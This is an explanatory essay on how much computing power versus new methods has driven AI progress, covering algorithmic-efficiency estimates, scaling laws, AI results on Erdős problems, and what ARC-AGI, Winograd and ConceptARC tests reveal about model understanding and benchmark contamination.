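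Like Allen and Greaves, both men say that the field lacks an idea, but neither thinks that researchers must first work out a science of cognition. Both proposals would also use a great deal of computing power, since a system that learns from experience or from video has far more to process than one that reads. The two men disagree with the large AI companies about how to use that power.

The companies have also moved some way towards Sutton's position. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), he and David Silver of DeepMind gave AlphaProof as an example of the approach they favour. The program learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. Post-training by reinforcement learning works in a similar way, so Sutton's criticism applies fully only to pretraining. The leading models of 2026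 learn from experience in his sense when a machine can check the result, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. For most other tasks, they still rely mainly on what people have written or on people's judgement of their answers.

### How much do better methods contribute?

Researchers can try to measure algorithmic progress instead of arguing from famous cases. They record the training compute and performance of many models from different years, then estimate how much less compute newer methods need to reach the same performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) with models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year. Their confidence interval for the halving time was five to fourteen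 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor between about 5.3 and 1.8.

A newer estimate, from December 2025, is higher but far less certain: algorithmic progress each year is equivalent to multiplying computing power by about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean no progress, while a factor of 50 would make three years of progress equivalent to a 125,000-fold increase in computing power.

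Anyone who wants to say whether ideas or computing power did more for AI has to pick a number from that range. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods multiply its value by three, the combined gain is fifteenfold. Because the factors multiply, logarithms give the natural way to divide the credit:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Combined gain with fivefold growth in training compute | Share due to better methods |
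|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 5 times | 0% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 41% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 53% |
| 50 times | 250 times | 71% |

The central estimates suggest that the two contributed about equally. The full range allows almost any answer.

More careful measurement may not fix this, because it may make no sense to divide progress between ideas and computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines an earlier finding that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each had contributed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and the others in their survey of published work added less than another factor of 10, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

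The researchers found the explanation by training models of increasing size. Many innovations saved the same modest proportion of computation at every size. But switching from older LSTM networks, which read text one word after another, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved a larger proportion the more computation they used. Including such effects, the researchers could account for a gain in efficiency of almost 7,000 times, most of it from the transformer, though part of that figure is extrapolated to sizes they did not train. Still, it means that a researcher with a small computer has seen far less progress since 2012 than a company with a large one.

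Alpha-beta pruning behaves in the same way. It reduces a chess program's search by a factor of at most 18 when the program looks two moves ahead, and at most about 750,000 when it looks eight moves ahead. Looking eight moves ahead takes both the pruning and a fast computer, and neither would have helped nearly as much alone. Because their effects multiply, the improvement can't be divided into a share due to the idea and a share due to the computer.

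Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast of a slowdown assumes that better methods are equally valuable at every scale. If the value of many ideas depends on scale, a slowdown would also make existing ideas less valuable, as well as making new ones harder to find.

### Testing ideas takes computing power

Researchers can seldom tell in advance whether a change to a neural network will help, so they train one version with the change and one without, and compare them. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to such experiments and other research. A company in that position uses most of its research computing to look for ideas, so it does not choose between ideas and computing power.

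The results on scale suggest that small experiments are often not good enough, so even a team of brilliant researchers may need many chips. A small test will miss an improvement that helps only large models, and it may show a gain that disappears in a large model. Researchers working with a ten-thousandth of the computation would not have seen the transformer's full advantage.

Economists ask how easily one input can replace another. In a standard formula, research output Y depends on computing power for experiments K and researchers' work L:

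Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If it is above one, either input can largely replace the other, but if it is below one, the scarcer input limits output. Suppose K and L both start at 1, and L then rises to 100, perhaps because AI systems do the work of researchers, while K stays at 1.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the researchers | Output with unlimited researchers |
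|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 30 times | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | About 2 times | 2 times |

Large numbers of AI researchers might produce ideas thirty times as fast or only twice as fast, depending on how easily researchers can replace computing power, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Preclude an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was about 2.6 when computing power was measured as a company's total research computing, which means researchers could replace chips fairly easily. It was about zero, meaning researchers could not replace chips at all, when the measure was how many experiments near the size of the largest current models the company could run.

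The second way of counting fits better with the finding that some ideas work only at scale. By this count, a company with ten times as many chips can run no more experiments than before if the leading models have also become ten times as large. But four companies over ten years provide very little data, and the answer changes completely with an assumption that the data can't confirm or rule out, so nobody should be confident about this number in either direction.

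### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of whether computation can produce ideas. An open problem has no known solution for a model to repeat, and doing more of a standard calculation has usually already failed to solve it. Proof assistants, which are programs such as Lean, can also check every step of a proof written in their formal language.

Researchers became more careful about claims of AI discoveries after October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a database of these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had done something useful by searching the literature and finding published solutions that Bloom did not know about, but it had not solved the problems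 itself. Weil deleted his post.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model produced a counterexample to an Erdős conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) counts this among the significant contributions that AI systems have made to research mathematics on their own. Around the beginning of August, OpenAI announced that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had obtained new results on ten open problems. Bloom, who had been scathing the year before, called them "big news". According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the results span geometry, coding theory, cryptography and other fields, and OpenAI describes some as solutions and others as "substantial progress". Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

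In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. That is only $200 per problem, but it is unclear from the statement whether the figure includes failed attempts. If it doesn't, and OpenAI tried several hundred problems and reported ten, the true cost per solution would be many times higher.

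To remove that doubt, Epoch AI built a test with fixed rules. Bloom chose 68 interesting and difficult problems from the 652 still open in his database in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with one attempt, no human help, and a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. Of the five systems tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%.

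At $300 each, all 68 attempts would cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 for each problem solved, which is fifty times OpenAI's figure. The gap does not show that OpenAI misled anyone, because the problems were different and Bloom had selected his for difficulty. Epoch AI also points out that a system may find the right idea and still fail to write the proof in Lean. But OpenAI's figure may leave out the cost of failed attempts, which the $10,000 includes.

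Progress has been quicker outside the fixed test. Epoch AI (2026) lists every solution to the 68 problems by anyone, with or without AI. By about the end of October, after roughly two months, the list included solutions to 17 problems, a quarter of the total. This isn't directly comparable with the two in the benchmark run, because some solvers may have spent far more than $300, tried many times, or guided a model towards a promising approach, and some may have used no AI. The best results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about how they got them. A fixed budget allows fair comparisons between systems, but it can't show how many more problems the same system would solve with a hundred times the money, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

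In early August none of OpenAI's ten results had been peer reviewed. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. Among the models Epoch AI has tested, the latest published cutoff for training data is June 2026, which is earlier than any known solution to these problems, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the new solutions. Bloom may still have missed an older paper that contains a solution, as happened in 2025.

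Even with those doubts, the results count against the view that computation can only repeat ideas people have already had. A trained network ran calculations and found a counterexample that experts had not found in decades of looking, which is a new idea by any ordinary standard. But the results don't show that the same approach would work without a proof checker. AlphaProof could train on a hundred million proofs because a machine checked every one, and nobody has a machine that can check a new theory of cognition or determine whether a robot has understood "jump".

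## What has more computing power done to results on tests of understanding?

Researchers have no automatic check for understanding, so they rely on tests that seem to require it, and programs have now passed several of them. Computing power grew enormously over the same years, but so did the number of published test questions that a model could learn from. Software changes alone have also sometimes changed a score by tens of points.

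### What scaling laws predict

Computing power has its most predictable effect on a model's ability to guess the next piece of text. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error at this task from its size, its data and its training compute. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a model called Chinchilla:

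L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it learned from. E is the error that even an ideal model would make, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. A/N^α is the extra error from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the extra error from having too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants A, B, α and β from more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters.

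Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must train on less text. With the best balance of model size and text, both extra terms shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is the training compute. The original exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 ≈ 0.154. Ten times the training compute therefore cuts the reducible error (everything above E) by about 30%, since 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70. Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times as much compute, or nearly three years of growth at a factor of five a year.

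*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) re-estimated the formula and found that the published constants fitted the data poorly, but the correction makes little difference to this example. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the two exponents are about equal in practice. If both are about 0.35, ten times the computation cuts the reducible error by about 33% instead of 30%.

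Equal exponents also mean that developers should increase model size and data at the same rate, keeping about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that GPT-3 had only one or two tokens per parameter. GPT-3's developers could have trained a better model with the same computing power if they had known how to divide it between model size and data.

Forecasters want to use formulas like this one for models far larger than any yet trained, but it is less reliable there. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to training runs with less computing power, then used it to predict the results of runs with more. The predictions got worse as the gap widened.

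### Why lower error is not yet understanding

L averages the error over every word, and few words depend much on understanding. Suppose a model has to predict the next word in a story that says Marta's fish was "raw in the". It can get "middle" from familiar phrases alone, but predicting two sentences later whether she pays the bill takes some grasp of what has happened. Both predictions count equally in L, so a model can lower its average error a good deal by getting better at stock phrases, spelling and address formats.

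The formula also covers only pretraining, but much of the recent progress came from post-training and from reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examines how computing power affected performance that people care about directly, in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained 49% to 94% of the improvement, depending on the field, but exponential increases in it brought only linear gains. If ten times the computation makes a chess program 100 rating points stronger, the next 100 points require another tenfold increase. None of the five fields is a test of understanding, and in several of them programs mostly do more of a known calculation. Results on tests of language and abstraction could follow a different pattern,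 and they have improved much less smoothly.

### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test based on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The test-taker must say what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Linguists call such a pair a Winograd schema, after the AI researcher Terry Winograd.

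The two versions have the same grammar and nearly the same words, so a program should gain little from knowing which words often occur together. A person answers by thinking about what happens when somebody packs a suitcase, and Levesque hoped that a program would need the same kind of common sense. A program that guesses gets half the answers right.

Programs took seven years to beat chance on the test, then about one more to do roughly as well as people. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first program to beat chance scored 57.1% on the original 285 examples in 2018. In 2019 a version of RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, scored 90.1%.

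Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) conceded that programs had beaten the test in the title of their history, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The concession carries some weight because Ernest Davis and his co-author Gary Marcus are prominent critics of the idea that language models understand what they read. But the programs that beat the test had an advantage, because they were large language models that their developers had trained further on problems of the same kind.

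Critics concluded that the test was weaker than it had looked. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* compares it with the Turing test, which programs can also exploit without the intelligence it was meant to detect. Some researchers proposed asking for an explanation as well as an answer, but then somebody has to either write a list of plausible explanations for the program to choose from on every question or judge the explanations it writes itself.

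This criticism is reasonable, although a sceptic can make it of any test that a program passes, as Bender and Koller were ready to do with translation. A score of 90% on 285 pronouns is also weak evidence of general common sense. It is weak evidence about the effect of computing power too, because the models of 2019 were much larger than earlier ones but also used a new design and had been trained on similar sentences.

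### Three generations of ARC

In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, a test meant to be one that practice would not help with. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule, such as filling each enclosed area with yellow, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other tasks should not help. People need about 30 seconds per task.

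*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the test changed as programs improved. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each task, which takes people about five minutes. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a handful of possible actions, and must find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The games test active learning, an ability on Mitchell's list that the earlier grids didn't test.

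| Test | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% on average, on a somewhat easier public set | 20% in 2020; 54% in 2024; 88% for a preview of OpenAI's o3 in late 2024; 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The designers checked that people can solve every task | 24% for the winner of the 2025 competition; 90.4% for Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | At least two of ten testers finished each game | 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 at launch; 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol; 30.2% for Opus 5; 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September |

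The figures for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. All the ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table use the foundation's standard test software.

The foundation often states that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that people can solve every game, not that the average player would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from logs of people's games that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the rules used for AI.

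Those rules are strict. If people typically need h actions to finish a level and a program needs a actions, the program scores (h/a)². A program that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, at which point the game stops. Later levels also count for more, so the first level of a five-level game contributes only a fifteenth of the score. A program that finished only the first level of every such game, using five times as many actions as people, would score about 0.3% overall. The scores at launch therefore made the models look somewhat less capable than they were, and the later rise exaggerates how much they improved.

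Even so, the models played in a qualitatively different way than before. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which the player has to copy a pattern by dipping a container in paint. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the action that rotated the container within four moves and the one that dipped it within six, but it never combined them to produce the pattern.

GPT-6 Astra kept notes on each game in its own compact shorthand, recording where the objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make in what order. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the most favourable software, Astra finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

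Astra's play, like its results in mathematics, counts against the view that such systems can only repeat what they have read, since nobody told it the rules or the goal. It leaves open how far this ability extends. The foundation says the result does not show human-level general intelligence, because the games are small and have fixed rules and goals.

### One model, two scores

Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, passes its action to the game and controls what the model remembers on its next turn.

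The foundation's Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows long.

The foundation tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

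| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the better harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than the same model scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness. More computation can't explain the gap, because the higher scores cost less. Changing the harness added 37 points to Astra's best score, more than the 32 points that separate Astra from Opus 5 when both use the Standard harness.

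OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and summarise old moves, while producing a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this test itself and was defending a product that had done badly, but the foundation's later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

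Which score is fairer depends on the question. Chollet objects to software built for the benchmark, and the results support his objection. With a harness developed at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but still scored 0% on another. Chollet does accept general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The 99.9% is relevant to what Astra can do, because people also remember their own thoughts. For how fast models have improved, the fair comparison is between 62.7% and the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol. News reports that compared 99.9% with 7.8% credited the model with a gain that came partly from the software.

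GPT-5.6 Sol scored low in large part because the test kept erasing its reasoning. The low scores of early 2026 may therefore be weaker evidence than many people thought that models lacked some basic capacity to learn.

### Defining a concept without being able to use it

The ARC tests measure whether a program gets the right result. Another test of understanding compares what a program says about a concept with how it uses that concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) began *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking why exams work for people. An exam covers only a tiny part of a subject, but it works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, which examiners know. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and also write bad haikus.

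The researchers define an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example or definition into valid and invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only with the right interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of Russian legend, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but has the wrong interpretation. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does, we can learn little about their understanding from exams written for people.

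To look for such cases, the researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychology. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models then had to recognise examples of each concept, produce their own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of the editing tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, explained correctly that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it answered correctly that it did not.

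The models answered about 28% of the yes-or-no questions on recognising examples wrongly, which the study reports as a failure rate of 55%. Guessing would get half of these questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing count as 100% failure.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the results. The post halves all the figures, but Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the one for recognition, so the objection doesn't affect the 40% failure rates. Its other main objection, that the study didn't give the tasks to people, is more serious. Students do memorise definitions they can't apply, and without a human comparison the study can't show that the pattern is absent in people, as its theory requires. The post's author still thinks people would fail less often than the models did.

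Mancoridis and colleagues also had each model judge its own examples later, without telling it where they came from. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so in fewer than 2%. DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison, because the company built its reasoning model, R1, by further training the base model of V3. R1 contradicted itself about a third as often as V3. But it did no better at producing examples, and it failed 52% of the editing tasks, while V3 failed 36%. Training a model to reason at length made it more consistent without clearly making it better at using the concepts it could define.

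No one appears to have rerun the study on the leading models of 2026, so its failure rates describe models that their developers have since replaced.

### Right answers for unintended reasons

A program can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the right answer without having the concept. ConceptARC tests for this with easy puzzles in the ARC format, grouped around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) found that people clearly outperformed the programs it tested. Later that year, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) still found a large gap between GPT-4 and people.

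By 2025 the gap in scores had closed. Beger, Yi and colleagues gave 480 ConceptARC tasks to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). o3 solved 77% of the tasks from text that used numbers for colours, while people had solved 73% from pictures.

Mitchell and the other researchers also asked each model for the rule it had found. In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each shape's colour, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary, and the rule gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

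About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept. The share was also about 27% for Gemini, but about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The researchers conclude that scores can overstate how much models reason like people.

The human figure is uncertain because about another 19% of people's rules were missing or too unclear to judge. If these rules were like the clear ones, people used an unintended rule about 9% of the time, and the difference from o3 remains large. If all of them were unintended, the figure for people would be 26% and the difference would disappear. That is unlikely, but the study's data don't exclude it. People might also have noticed patterns in the code numbers if they had seen those instead of pictures.

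Other possible objections are weaker. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but its answer followed from that rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. Judging the rules takes some discretion, but pairs of judges agreed about 85% of the time.

The same method can also reveal understanding that a score misses. When o3 received the tasks as pictures and could run its own code, it stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the right grid for only 29%. It often found the rule but got the size of the grid or the position of an object wrong.

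*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat on newer models. The original tasks have been public since 2023, so models may have learned from them. Mondorf and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates new tasks for the same 16 concepts, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. They tested eight models whose weights anyone can download, which excludes the most capable models. The best of the eight, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the answers right. It scored 83% on tasks about the centre of a grid but only 33% on tasks that involve counting.

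Each task asked the model to apply one rule to ten new grids, and the best model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of tasks. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would have got all ten right only about 1% of the time. Its correct answers were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, as one would expect if it often found a workable rule. But a model that had found the right rule and applied it carefully would have solved every grid in the task. Mondorf and colleagues scored only the grids and not the stated rules, so nobody yet knows whether newer models rely less on accidental patterns than o3 did.

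### What raised the scores?

A test score can rise because developers used more computation to train the model, because the model uses more computation to answer, because someone found better methods, or because the model was trained on the test or something like it. New products usually combine these changes, and companies seldom disclose enough to separate their effects. A few comparisons hold at least one of these factors roughly constant.

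The results of Mondorf and colleagues include two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models in similar sizes:

| | Smaller model (8 or 9 billion parameters) | Larger model (32 or 27 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (2025) | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 32.9% | 63.5% |

Within each generation, a model three or four times as large scored about two to two and a half times as high. This is some of the clearest evidence that size helps with new puzzles, but a larger model also does more calculation for every word of its answer, so the effect isn't purely due to training compute. Scores rose more between generations, by a factor of six to eight, and the small model of 2026 scored three times as high as the large one of 2025. The gain between generations could come from better methods, more training data, longer post-training or practice on similar puzzles, and we can't tell which from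 the scores alone.

Pretraining alone did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. Training compute grew five times a year, or about 600-fold from 2020 to 2024, but the ARC Prize Foundation reports that even the base models of March 2026, which answer without reasoning first, perform poorly on the test. Scores rose sharply only with reasoning models such as o3. The foundation concludes that pretraining teaches models to recombine patterns they have seen. It has a stake in that view, since Chollet designed the test to prove something similar, but the scores are consistent with it.

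Size may not help equally with every aspect of meaning. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the properties that people and language models associate with abstract words. The models relied more on other words and less on experience than people did, and larger models did not appear to resemble people more closely. But the test measures only resemblance to people, and a model could use the word "justice" competently without sharing people's associations with it.

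The effect of computation at the time of answering is easier to isolate, because researchers can change the reasoning effort without changing the model. Without tools, o3's score on ConceptARC rose from 68% at low effort to 77% at medium. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. But its total cost fell by almost a third, presumably because it wasted fewer moves, so greater effort per move doesn't always mean more computation overall.

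Scores typically level off as thinking time increases, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, peaks at about 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

When scores rise and costs fall, better methods are the most likely cause. The winner of the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 used a model with only 4 billion parameters. Its designers trained it on artificial puzzles, then trained it again on each new puzzle as it attempted that puzzle. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) tested models on a detective board game in which players draw conclusions from written evidence. Over nine months of 2025, the best models rose from the bottom quarter to the top 14% when ranked against a group of computer science students, and newer models scored higher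 at lower cost. Cheaper hardware might explain part of the saving, but it would hardly explain the better reasoning. The models still did worse when the evidence came in longer texts.

Practice is the hardest cause to rule out. ARC's official test sets are private, but a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train a model on the solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this has happened, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the foundation's instructions had not mentioned it.

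Training on a specific kind of task can also make up for a large difference in model size. Mondorf and colleagues trained a specialised model from scratch on puzzles from their generator, and it scored 17.6%, compared with 10.5% for Qwen3-32B, a general model.

Private tests offer a partial check. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game built on common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on this type of puzzle game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

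OpenAI released Astra almost six months after ARC-AGI-3 appeared, so the same doubt applies to its scores. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, so memorised solutions probably don't explain the scores, but practice on thousands of similar games could have raised them. To measure that effect, a developer would have to train two copies of a model with the same computing power, exclude such games from one copy's training data, and publish both scores.
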